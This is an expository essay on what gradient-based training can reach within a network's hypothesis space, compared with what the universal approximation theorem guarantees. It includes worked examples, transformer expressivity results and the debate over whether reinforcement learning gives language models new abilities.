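# What gradient-based training can find, and what the universal approximation theorem guarantees

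## Models, parameters and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training program starts from more or less random values and changes them in many small steps, each meant to lower the network's error on a collection of examples. The usual method for choosing the steps is gradient descent, which needs only derivatives. The universal approximation theorem, known since the late 1980s, guarantees that large enough networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. It doesn't guarantee that training will find the parameter values that give such an approximation.

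### Functions with blanks to fill in

A *model* is a function with blanks in it, and its *parameters* are the numbers that fill them. The simplest case is a straight line, y = a·x + b. Cotra's *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* calls this formula a template and a and b its blank spaces. Setting a = 24.578 and b = 3.87 gives one particular line, and other numbers give another.

The *hypothesis space* is the set of all functions the model can compute under some setting of its parameters. Here it contains every non-vertical line but not the parabola y = x², because no choice of a and b produces a curve. The *state space* is the set of parameter settings that training may visit. Here it is the plane of all pairs (a, b), where each point represents one line.

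On a real computer, both collections are finite. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, note that an infinite family of functions becomes finite when the machine stores each parameter in 64 bits. Two such parameters can describe at most 2¹²⁸ lines, which is still far too many to try one by one, so training has to search.

### A ReLU network with one hidden layer

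In the line model every setting gives a different function, so the distinction between settings and functions looks pedantic. It stops looking pedantic with the smallest useful neural network, which Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, writes as a sum:

f(x) = a₁·σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂·σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₖ·σ(wₖ·x + bₖ)

The input x is a list of d numbers. Each wⱼ is a list of d *weights*, and wⱼ·x is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight. The *bias* bⱼ is a number that shifts this sum. The *activation function* is σ. In a *ReLU network* (rectified linear unit), σ(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output weight aⱼ scales the result. Each of the k terms is one *hidden unit*, and together they form the hidden layer, so called because its values are neither the input nor the output.

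A network with d inputs and k hidden units has k·(d + 2) parameters, because each hidden unit has d weights, one bias and one output weight. Ye draws a network with three inputs and four hidden units, which has 20 parameters and therefore a 20-dimensional state space.

All of the network's flexibility comes from the activation function σ. Ye points out that σ must not be a straight-line function, since a sum of straight-line functions is another one. Without the max, those 20 parameters could represent only the functions that four numbers can (three slopes and an intercept). With the max and a single input, each unit is flat on one side of the point x = −bⱼ/wⱼ and slopes on the other, and the network is a chain of straight pieces with at most k bends. Deeper networks feed the outputs of one layer into the next, but the pieces stay straight. Petersen and Zech (2024) prove in *Mathematical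 theory of deep learning* that ReLU networks of all sizes, taken together, compute exactly the continuous piecewise linear functions. The transformers behind today's language models contain other operations and are not piecewise linear, but they still have parameters, a state space and a hypothesis space in the same sense.

A network with one input and two hidden units, with a₁ = a₂ = 1, w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and both biases zero, computes f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which is the absolute value |x|. At x = −3, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 3, so the output is 3. Doubling w₁ and halving a₁ leaves the function unchanged, because ½·max(0, 2x) = max(0, x), and the same works for any positive factor. Swapping the two units also leaves it unchanged. Infinitely many points in this six-dimensional state space therefore represent |x|, an instance of Petersen and Zech's general remark that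 different weights and biases typically yield the same function.

### Loss, gradient and one step by hand

Training needs a score. The *training data* are pairs of an input xᵢ and a desired output yᵢ, and the *loss* is the number that training tries to lower, a measure of the error on those pairs. A common choice is the average squared error over n pairs:

L(θ) = (1/n) · [ (f(x₁) − y₁)² + … + (f(xₙ) − yₙ)² ]

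Here θ stands for all the parameters. The data are constants, so L is a function of θ alone.

The *gradient* of L, written ∇L(θ), is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly and all the others stayed put. Taken together the entries point in the direction in which the loss climbs fastest, so gradient descent goes the opposite way:

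new parameters = old parameters − η · ∇L(old parameters)

The positive number η is the *step size*, or learning rate. The University of British Columbia course notes *Optimization* give the same rule, with a starting point that is usually zero or drawn at random from a bell curve.

One parameter is enough to see the rule work. Let the model be f(x) = w·x, and let the training data be the single pair x = 1, y = 2. The loss is (w − 2)² and its derivative is 2(w − 2). Start at w = 5. The loss there is 9 and the gradient is 6, so a step size of 1/6 gives

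w = 5 − (1/6)·6 = 4

and the loss falls to 4. From w = 4 the gradient is 4, the next value is 3.333 and the loss is 1.778. These are the numbers in a table from *Greedy Local Search*, a set of lecture slides from Northwestern University, which carries the descent through fourteen steps to 2.010. Every step removes a third of the remaining distance, so w gets as near to 2 as anyone has patience for and, in exact arithmetic, never arrives.

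The step size can determine whether gradient descent reaches the minimum. With the same model, data and starting point, η = 1/2 takes the parameter from 5 to the minimum at 2 in one step. With η = 1, it alternates between 5 and −1 forever, and the loss stays at 9.

The procedure is essentially the same for a network with millions of parameters. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all the derivatives in one sweep. Most practitioners use *stochastic* gradient descent, which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of the data.

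The *gradient function* is the rule that gives the direction of the next step at each parameter setting. In the example, its value at w is −2(w − 2), which is −6 at w = 5, +4 at w = 0 and zero at w = 2, where training stops. The rule depends on the loss, the data, the parametrisation (how the parameters enter the function) and the optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into steps). Some optimisers, such as Adam, also keep running averages of earlier gradients, so the direction also depends on those. In every case, the search uses only local information. The Northwestern slides compare this style of search to climbing Everest "in thick fog with amnesia".

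### Where the data come from

People usually train a model to get good outputs on inputs that were not among the examples, not just low loss on the training pairs. To make exact statements about performance on new inputs, learning theorists assume that the training inputs are drawn, usually independently, from a probability distribution called the *training distribution*. Its *support* is the region of inputs to which it gives positive probability. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the support is the interval from 0 to 1. The input 0.4137 lies inside it even if no training example has that value, and the input −3 lies outside.

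The *risk* is the average error over the whole distribution, while the loss covers only the sample. The two can differ widely, as an example from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David shows. A newcomer to an island learns to predict from colour and softness whether a papaya is tasty, and half of all papayas there are. Suppose the newcomer's rule repeats the known answer for any papaya in the sample and answers "not tasty" for every other. Its error is zero on the sample and one half on the island's papayas, however large the sample is.

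That failure happens inside the support and increases the risk. Errors outside the support don't affect the risk, because inputs with probability zero add nothing to an average. The LessWrong post *The extrapolation problem* draws a similar line between the "interpolation zone", the bounded region that the training data occupy, and the "extrapolation zone", everything beyond it.

### What the programmer settles before any data arrive

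Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David require the learner to choose the set of candidate functions before seeing the data. For a neural network, the programmer does this by specifying an architecture, which consists of the number of units, how they connect and which activation function they use. Ye also uses "architecture" to mean a network whose structure is complete but whose parameter values are not yet set.

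The programmer also chooses which parameters to train. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) fixes half of the output weights at +1 and half at −1, and uses gradient descent to train only the other parameters. Under the same restriction, the two-unit network above would have one output weight of +1 and one of −1. Its hypothesis space would then no longer contain |x|, because the unit with weight +1 would have to increase in both directions and a single ReLU unit increases in at most one.

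Models with the same hypothesis space can have different gradient functions, and the difference can determine whether training succeeds. For example, f(x) = w·x and f(x) = u·v·x can both compute every non-vertical line through the origin and nothing else, but the state space is a line for the first and a plane for the second. Suppose we train each on the earlier pair, x = 1 and y = 2, with all parameters starting at zero. The derivative for w is −4, so gradient descent with a suitable step size moves w towards 2. The derivatives for u and v are 2(uv − 2)·v and 2(uv − 2)·u, which are both zero at the start, so neither parameter ever moves and the loss stays at 4.

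The programmer's design determines the formula for the gradient, and the data supply values for some of its variables. For the model w·x with squared error, the descent direction is −2x(w·x − y), where x and y come from the data. The pair (1, 2) gives −2(w − 2), and a different pair would give different directions by the same formula. In practice, engineers often look at the data first, or try several architectures and keep the best, so their knowledge of the problem influences the design. Within a single run, though, the design normally stays fixed and the data only supply the values of x and y.

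The data alone could not have determined these choices either. A puzzle in Nautilus' *The Fundamental Limits of Machine Learning* has 1 and 4 giving 5, 2 and 5 giving 12, and 3 and 6 giving 21. Adding each pair to the previous answer fits all three rows, and so does multiplying the first number by one more than the second. If the next pair is 8 and 11, the first rule gives 40 and the second gives 96. The answer depends on which patterns somebody decided to allow, a preference that learning theorists call an inductive bias.

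### Four separate questions

Whether a trained network is any good breaks up into four questions, and a yes to one of them does not settle the others:

1. Does the hypothesis space hold a good function?
2. Does training find it?
3. Does the function found behave well on inputs beyond the data?
4. If it did not, would anyone notice?

Textbooks already keep much of this apart. Petersen and Zech sort the theory of deep learning into approximation, optimisation and generalisation, and Telgarsky (2021), in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, makes the same division into an equation. Write R for the risk and R̂ for the loss on the training data. Let f̂ be the function that training returns and f̄ some good reference function in the hypothesis space. Then

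R(f̂) = [R(f̂) − R̂(f̂)] + [R̂(f̂) − R̂(f̄)] + [R̂(f̄) − R(f̄)] + R(f̄)

The equation holds because its terms cancel, and it is useful for dividing the trained function's error among its sources. Suppose the reference function has an error of 0.02 on both the sample and the distribution, while the trained function has an error of 0.05 on the sample and 0.09 on the distribution. The hypothesis space accounts for 0.02 of that 0.09 (or less, if it contains a better function than the reference), training's failure to match the reference for 0.03, and the difference between the sample and the distribution for 0.04.

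Universal approximation theorems concern the term R(f̄), not the optimisation term, and people who explain the theorem carefully usually point this out. Cotra writes that a good setting of the weights may exist but gradient descent may be astronomically unlikely to find it. Riddle (1999), in a lecture note on neural networks, writes that the part of the state space reachable from the starting weights may not include all possible weights. The product model stuck at u = v = 0 is about the smallest example of gradient descent failing to reach good weights.

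The equation doesn't involve inputs outside the support, because every R in it is an average over the training distribution. For example, suppose the earlier two-unit network has w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1, a₁ = 1 and zero biases, and the training inputs lie between 0 and 1 with desired output |x|. The second unit outputs 0 on all of these inputs, so the loss is zero for any value of a₂. The derivative with respect to a₂ is therefore also zero, and training doesn't change a₂. But at x = −3 the network outputs 3·a₂, which is the correct answer, 3, if a₂ started at 1, and −3 if it started at −1.

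Ye asks how to judge whether a model has the right parameters when nobody knows the true function. In this example, the usual criteria can't distinguish the two versions of the network. Both have zero training loss, and both would get every fresh test example from the same distribution right, because those examples would also lie between 0 and 1. At x = −3 both return ordinary numbers, and nothing in the output shows which one is wrong.

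## Can training find a function the model cannot express?

Training cannot find a function the model cannot express. It starts at some parameter setting θ₀, and each step produces a new one, θ₁, then θ₂, and so on. Each setting assigns a number to every parameter, so it defines a function in the hypothesis space. Training returns one of these settings, so the function it finds is in the hypothesis space.

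This argument doesn't depend on gradients, so it also holds for random guessing, and it holds for any loss and any amount of data. But it doesn't establish which functions in the hypothesis space training can reach. The *reachable set* is the set of functions that a given training procedure can reach from its usual starting points in feasible time, and it can be much smaller than the hypothesis space. For example, if gradient descent on the product model u·v·x starts at u = v = 0, it stays there and reaches only the flat line y = 0.

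### A straight line fitted to a parabola

Let the model be y = a·x + b and the target y = x², with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. With unlimited data, the average squared error is

L(a, b) = ∫₀¹ (x² − ax − b)² dx = 1/5 + a²/3 + b² + ab − a/2 − 2b/3

The derivatives of the loss are 2a/3 + b − 1/2 with respect to a, and a + 2b − 2/3 with respect to b. At a = b = 0 the loss is 0.2 and the gradient is (−1/2, −2/3). One step of size 1/2 leads to a = 1/4 and b = 1/3, where the loss is about 0.068. Further steps approach a = 1 and b = −1/6, the only point where both derivatives are zero.

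So the best line is x − 1/6, and its mean squared error is 1/180, or about 0.0056. The line is 1/6 below the parabola at both ends of the interval and 1/12 above it in the middle. More data or training steps won't reduce the error.

The gradient is zero even though the error isn't, because the gradient reflects only error that changing a or b could reduce. The remaining error is r(x) = x² − x + 1/6. Changing b adds a constant to the line, and changing a adds a multiple of x. Neither change helps, because r(x) and x·r(x) both average to zero.

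The same thing happens in neural networks with few parameters. In *On Non-Approximability of Zero Loss Global L2 Minimizers by Gradient Descent*, Chen and Muñoz Ewald (2023) consider networks with fewer parameters than numbers to match (the number of training examples times the number of outputs per example). They show that the gradient can be zero while some error remains that no small change in the parameters can affect. They conclude that, for training data without special structure, no parameter setting gives such a ReLU network zero loss. Similarly, the line has only two parameters, so it can't fit three points exactly unless they happen to lie on a line.

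### Targets that training only approaches

The best line stays a fixed distance from the parabola. Other hypothesis spaces don't contain the target but do contain functions as close to it as anyone likes. For example, take a network with two hidden units and the softplus activation, σ(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ), which is a smooth version of the ReLU. Give the units input weights h and −h, give both the output weight 4/h², and add a constant at the output:

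f(x) = (4/h²) · [σ(hx) + σ(−hx) − 2·ln 2]

At x = 1, where the target is 1, this network outputs 0.961 for h = 1, 0.9996 for h = 0.1 and 0.999996 for h = 0.01, while the output weights grow from 4 to 400 to 40,000. No setting gives x² exactly, because a softplus network grows at most in proportion to x when x is large, and x² grows faster. The network can't equal x² on the interval from 0 to 1 either. Both functions are analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so if they agreed on any interval they would agree everywhere.

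Kranz, Gallon and colleagues (2025), in *SAD Neural Networks*, proved that gradient training can follow a path like this forever. Their theorem concerns gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and has these conditions:

- The target is a polynomial of degree at least two.
- The network is fully connected, and its activation function is analytic, grows no faster than a straight line and meets a technical condition from logic. Softplus, the hyperbolic tangent and GELU (an activation used in GPT-3) all qualify.
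- One hidden layer has at least r·(C(n+m, m) − m) units, where n is the degree, m the number of inputs, r the number of outputs and C(n+m, m) the number of ways to choose m things from n+m. The other layers must be at least as wide as the input or the output, depending on their position.
- The training set is large enough, and the loss has at some point fallen below a certain threshold ε.

Under these conditions the loss goes to zero and the size of the parameter vector goes to infinity. For x² the width formula gives C(3, 1) − 1 = 2 units, as in the softplus network above. The architecture stays fixed, whereas the universal approximation theorem allows the network to grow as the tolerance shrinks.

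The theorem excludes ReLU networks, for which a best setting of the parameters exists, and training with weight decay, which penalises large parameters. It also doesn't cover ordinary gradient descent with finite steps, so Kranz and colleagues tested that case experimentally. They trained networks with three hidden layers on polynomials in one, two and four variables, using five activation functions and twenty random starts for each. The parameters grew as the loss fell, even without a specially chosen starting point. The same happened when they trained networks to solve two differential equations and to classify handwritten digits.

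A finite run can show growth but not divergence to infinity. The four-variable experiment also falls outside the theorem, because its target has degree 11, for which the formula gives 1,361 units, and the widest layer had only 40. Kranz and colleagues note, though, that their bound is larger than necessary in many cases.

Growing parameters don't prove that the model cannot express the target, either. Chen and Muñoz Ewald give a model with one parameter, θ, whose output is θ/(θ² + 1) and whose target is zero. Setting θ = 0 gives the target exactly, and gradient flow converges to it from any start between −1 and 1. But from θ = 2, θ grows without bound while the loss goes to zero.

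This doesn't contradict the containment argument, because at every finite time the network computes a function in its hypothesis space. Training on a real computer stops after finitely many steps, and rounding limits accuracy even earlier. In the softplus network with h = 10⁻⁸, the bracket should be about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ at x = 1. That is below the rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic for numbers near 0.69, and the output weight then magnifies the rounding error by 4 × 10¹⁶. But the limit does change what "cannot express" means in practice, since a model that can't express x² may have an error of at least 1/180 or one too small to matter.

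### Changing the space during the search

An engineer who sees the line's loss stuck at 1/180 can add a third parameter, c, and fit y = c·x² + a·x + b instead. With c = 0, the new model computes the same line, so the loss is unchanged and the derivatives for a and b are still zero. But the derivative for c is −1/90, so gradient descent starts moving again and can bring the loss down to zero at c = 1, a = b = 0.

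The old gradient could not have led to this change, because it had no entry for c. Someone had to add c to the model, just as someone would have to add new hidden units or change the activation function.

In architecture search, a program makes such changes. It generates a network, trains it, records the score and generates another. This can find functions that the first network couldn't express, but the program has a hypothesis space too, which is the set of functions computable by any network it could generate. A program that tries only polynomials up to degree five will never return a sine curve. Some methods attach an adjustable weight to each candidate part and use gradient descent to select among the parts, all of which the designer supplied before training began.

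### Running the network more than once

A small network can compute more if its output is fed back in as its next input. For example, two ReLU units can compute t(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1/2). Between 0 and 1, this function rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so it has two straight pieces. Applying it twice gives four pieces, and applying it ten times gives 1,024. One pass through two hidden units can produce at most three. The extra pieces come from the loop, which adds no parameters.

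Language models work in such a loop. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and produces one more token. The surrounding program appends that token to the sequence and runs the network again. If the model writes intermediate steps before its answer, a practice called chain of thought, each step can build on the results of earlier ones.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results that compare transformers with circuits of simple logic gates. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long its input. Without written steps, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a moderate number of gates, including gates that take a majority vote over their inputs.

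Keeping track of the order of five objects while somebody swaps them is probably outside TC⁰. If the order is A B C D E, swapping the first two gives B A C D E, and then swapping the second and third gives B C A D E. Each swap is easy, but it acts on the result of all the swaps before it. A model that writes down the current order after every swap only has to do one easy step at a time. Li and colleagues prove in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that a number of written steps proportional to the input length is enough for this problem, and for every other problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve in one reading of the input. More generally, T written steps are enough to compute anything that a circuit with T gates can.

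Which problems a transformer can solve depends on how many steps it takes. Merrill and Sabharwal show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the transformer can solve only problems that need very little memory. If standard conjectures hold, these don't include finding out whether one-way streets lead from one place to another. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes Merrill and Sabharwal's work as showing that if the number of steps may grow as a polynomial in the input length, transformers solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

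The steps can also happen inside the model, without text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that a transformer which feeds its internal values back through its layers can do every deterministic computation that written steps allow, in the same number of rounds.

Tools extend the system in a different way. If the model writes "37 × 48" and a calculator program inserts 1,776, the system multiplies correctly whether or not the network could do so alone.

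In all these cases the system can do more than the hypothesis space of a single pass allows, so the containment argument applies to the larger system. Once the loop, the tools and the maximum number of steps are fixed, each parameter setting determines what the whole system does with every input (or how likely it is to do each thing, if the program picks tokens at random), and training can only choose among these behaviours. The theorems describe what some parameter setting can compute, but not whether training finds that setting.

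### Solutions that nobody expected

Programs that learned Go or Atari games by trial and error have found strategies that were new to human players. Some parameter setting could produce each of these strategies before the first game, so training did not leave the space the designers had set up. The designers had specified a network and a way of turning its outputs into moves, but they had never listed the strategies that such a network could play. Even the line model has too many settings for anyone to have looked at more than a tiny fraction of them.

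### Does reinforcement learning add abilities to a language model?

Researchers disagree about a different kind of novelty in language models: whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards produces a model that can solve problems the base model couldn't, or one that just solves the same problems more reliably. A *base model* is the model before reinforcement learning, usually after training on a large amount of text. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program gives the model problems with checkable answers, samples several attempts at each, and changes the parameters so that correct attempts become more likely.

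Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* with *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k sampled attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 0.01, that is 1% with one attempt and about 92% with 256. A high k therefore reveals abilities that a single attempt would usually miss.

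They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH, and tested it on 821 others. These are the percentages for GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
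|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The success rate on the first attempt nearly tripled on the test problems, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell by about five percentage points. But when Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms on the same test, three of them raised that share slightly above the base model's 69.1%.

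Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. On a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a range of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those. Lucky guesses can't explain much of this. The researchers read the solutions to the hardest solvable problems in a set of school mathematics questions, and for 24 of the 25 that the base model had answered, at least one solution was sound. They conclude that the base model limits what current reinforcement learning achieves.

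The main reply came from ProRL (2025), in which Liu and colleagues trained a much smaller model for much longer. *RLVE* (2025) reports that training the second version of that model took over 20,000 hours on H100 processors and used about 136,000 problems from mathematics, programming, logic and other fields. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), ProRL claims that prolonged training lets a model solve some problems that the base model failed even under extensive sampling.

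Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, checked this claim question by question, mostly with thousands of attempts per question. Of 3,404 questions, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that its base model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first version succeeded at the first attempt 96% of the time, against 12% for the base model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. These results suggest that training does produce some new solutions, as ProRL claims, but that most of the improvement is in reliability, as Yue and colleagues argue.

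Chen, Zheng and colleagues offer an explanation for the losses in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026). Training typically samples eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate 256 attempts are practically certain to include a success. Further training on the problem therefore can't raise its pass@256, but it concentrates the model on fewer kinds of solution, at the expense of other problems. In their experiment, the last fifteen of twenty passes through the training data raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%, averaged over two sets of hard problems.

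When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no successes in the eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on both sets. Even ordinary training made it possible to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times. The base model may have failed some of these by chance, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. The experiments also used only models of about seven billion parameters and a single training set.

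Other results are mixed on whether reinforcement learning takes a model beyond what its base model can do. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts, although longer training brought a modest gain in reasoning. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had learned only one of two reasoning strategies improved up to a point and then levelled off, while a model that had seen both learned to pick the right one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains beyond the base model when training follows a curriculum.

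Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a solution shrinks exponentially with its length. If a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.7, it completes the solution about twice in a hundred million attempts. If training raises the probability per step to 0.95, the model succeeds about once in thirteen attempts. It has learned no new kind of step, but it now solves a problem that the base model would not have solved with any realistic amount of sampling.

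The limits these experiments find in the base model are on what it is likely to output with one setting of its weights, not on what its weights could be set to compute. Wu and colleagues note that the base model gives every finite answer some positive probability, unless the sampling rules forbid it, though that probability is often far too small to matter.

A model with a single parameter θ shows the difference. It answers one question correctly with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so it is right about once in 22,000 attempts at θ = −10 and almost always right at θ = 10. Both are possible settings of the same model. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at θ = −10, samples eight attempts at a time, and gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Only about one batch in 2,750 contains a correct answer, and the simplest form of the algorithm doesn't change θ after the others.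 If the model is instead trained to imitate the correct answer, the gradient is strong from the first step.

Yue and colleagues saw the same difference in a real model. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version distilled from the much larger and stronger DeepSeek-R1, meaning that it was trained to imitate solutions DeepSeek-R1 had written. The distilled version solved clearly more problems at every k they tried. The two models have the same architecture and differ only in their parameter values, so the hypothesis space already contained a model that could solve the extra problems.

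## What the universal approximation theorem states

Training can't leave the hypothesis space, so it matters how much that space contains. The universal approximation theorem answers this for networks of all sizes taken together. Pinkus (1999), in *Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks*, states it for networks with one hidden layer. Let σ be a continuous activation function that is not a polynomial. Then

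- for every continuous function f of n real inputs,
- for every compact set K of inputs,
- and for every tolerance ε > 0,

there are a number of hidden units r and a setting of the weights and biases for which the network g satisfies |f(x) − g(x)| < ε at every point x of K.

For inputs made of finitely many numbers, a *compact set* is a region that is bounded and includes its boundary. The interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints is compact, but the whole number line is not. The boundary matters because of functions like 1/x, which is continuous for x > 0 but grows without limit near zero. The output of a network with a continuous activation is bounded for x between 0 and 1, so it can't stay close to 1/x as x approaches zero.

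The tolerance bounds the largest error on K, not the average error. The network is chosen after the target function, K and the tolerance are fixed, so it can depend on all three.

### Building the approximation for x²

For ReLU networks with one input, the proof is short enough to do by hand. Take x² between 0 and 1, mark N + 1 evenly spaced points on the parabola, and join neighbouring points with straight lines. The first line has slope 1/N and each later one is steeper by 2/N. One ReLU unit supplies the initial slope, and each of the others switches on at a marked point and adds 2/N:

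f(x) = (1/N)·max(0, x) + (2/N)·[max(0, x − 1/N) + max(0, x − 2/N) + … + max(0, x − (N−1)/N)]

That makes N units. For N = 2 the network is ½·max(0, x) + max(0, x − ½), which gives 0, 0.25 and 1 at the three marked points. Between two neighbouring points p and q, the line is above the parabola by (x − p)(q − x). This gap is largest at the midpoint, where it equals a quarter of the squared spacing. The spacing is 1/N, so the largest error is 1/(4N²), which is 0.0625 for N = 2, 0.0025 for N = 10 and 0.000025 for N = 100.

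The same construction works for any continuous target on the interval. Because the interval is compact, for any ε the points can be spaced closely enough that the target varies by less than ε between neighbours. The straight lines then stay within ε of the target. If the target isn't zero at x = 0, one more unit with input weight 0 and bias 1 adds the missing constant.

The number of units needed depends on the activation. Sutherland (2025), in *Universal Approximation*, builds a staircase from threshold units, which output 0 below some point and 1 above it. If the target's slope never exceeds M, then M/ε units (rounded up) are enough for a tolerance of ε. The slope of x² reaches 2, so for a tolerance of 0.0025 this construction uses 800 threshold units, compared with ten ReLU units. Sutherland adds that a new step is necessary only where the target has changed by more than ε, which reduces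 the number of threshold units to about 400.

The theorem covers only continuous targets, but many classification problems have targets with jumps. If the target is 0 up to x = 0.5 and 1 beyond it, a continuous network must be wrong by at least one half somewhere near the jump. But two ReLU units can make a ramp from 0 at x = 0.5 to 1 at x = 0.51, which is wrong on only 1% of the interval. More generally, Cybenko (1989) proved in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* that for any division of the unit cube into finitely many classes (with a mild technical condition), a network can make the misclassified share of the cube arbitrarily small.

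### Why the order matters

Changing any of the three things that come before the network can make the ten-unit network inadequate:

- **The tolerance.** Ten ReLU units make at most ten bends, so the network has at most eleven straight pieces between 0 and 1, and at least one of them covers 1/11 of the interval or more. No straight line gets closer to x² than an eighth of the squared length of the piece. Every ten-unit network is therefore wrong by at least 1/968 somewhere, or about 0.00103, and none meets a tolerance of 0.001.
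- **The set.** On the interval from 0 to 10, ten evenly spaced units give an error of 0.25. Getting back to 0.0025 with even spacing takes 100.
- **The target.** For sin(100x) between 0 and 1, which oscillates about sixteen times, joining the dots to within 0.0025 takes about 708 units.

In the theorem, the network and its size can depend on the function being approximated and the accuracy required. Pinkus compares this with polynomials, which can approximate any continuous function on an interval, but not if their degree is limited to five, for example. He notes that networks with a fixed number of hidden units also generally have a minimum error, whatever their activation function.

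There are exceptions, but they depend on activation functions that nobody would use in practice. Hutter, in *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory*, describes a smooth function whose graph contains, one after another, good approximations to every continuous curve. A single unit with this activation can approximate any continuous function of one input, because its bias can shift the right stretch of the graph into place. With two hidden layers and a similar activation, (4n + 3)(2n + 1) units in the first layer and 4n + 3 in the second are enough to approximate any continuous function of n inputs to any accuracy. For ten inputs, that is 946 units in total.

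Even here the weights depend on the target and the tolerance. Hutter objects that two nearly identical curves can be very far apart on the graph, so a small improvement in the output may require an enormous jump in a parameter, with bad approximations in between. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it is unlikely to make such a jump.

### From sigmoids to any non-polynomial activation

Interest in the question grew in the 1980s because networks with hidden layers were working in practice and nobody knew how general their success was. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown in 1969 that networks without a hidden layer can represent very little, not even "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (1989), Hornik, Stinchcombe and White asked whether the newer successes reflected a general capability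 or were "merely flukes".

Pinkus lists four much-cited papers from 1989 that answered the question for broad classes of activation functions. Three of them are the usual references for the theorem. Cybenko proved it for every continuous sigmoidal function, meaning one that tends to 0 on the far left and 1 on the far right. Ken-ichi Funahashi independently proved it for continuous sigmoidal functions that never decrease. Hornik and colleagues allowed jumps but, like Funahashi, required that the function never decrease. The fourth paper, by Carroll and Dickinson, measured the error by an average rather than its largest value.

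Cybenko's proof assumes, for contradiction, that sigmoid networks with one hidden layer cannot approximate some continuous function on the unit cube to arbitrary accuracy. A standard theorem of functional analysis then lets us assign positive and negative weights, not all zero, to parts of the cube so that the weighted total of every possible hidden unit's output is zero. As a sigmoid unit's input weights grow, its output approaches a step across a flat cut through the cube. The total weight on either side of every such cut must therefore also be zero, and Cybenko shows that this is possible only if the weights are zero everywhere. This contradicts the choice of weights that were not all zero, so the networks can approximate every continuous function on the cube to arbitrary accuracy.

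The argument doesn't produce a network or show how big one would have to be. Cybenko writes that he considered only existence, and that he strongly suspects most approximation problems need "astronomical numbers of terms".

Four years later, Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, found the exact condition on the activation. Apart from mild restrictions on where it may jump, it only has to be something other than a polynomial. Their proof for smooth activations has three steps:

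1. Take two units whose input weights differ by a small amount h, subtract one from the other and divide by h. As h shrinks, the result approaches a derivative. At input weight zero this derivative is x·σ′(b), a multiple of x.
2. Repeat this to get multiples of x², x³ and every higher power. Because σ is not a polynomial, each power has some bias b at which the multiple isn't zero.
3. Add the powers together to get any polynomial. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can approximate every continuous function on an interval, so networks can too.

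The earlier softplus network that approached x² is an example of step 2, and its output weights grew as h shrank because of the division by h². For several inputs, Leshno and colleagues use the fact that sums of functions that each vary in only one direction can approximate any continuous function. For activations that aren't smooth, such as the ReLU, they first average many shifted copies into a smooth function.

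Polynomial activations fail because adding units doesn't raise the degree of the network's output. If σ(z) = z², a network with one hidden layer computes a quadratic, however many units it has. Every quadratic differs from x³ by at least 1/4 somewhere between −1 and 1.

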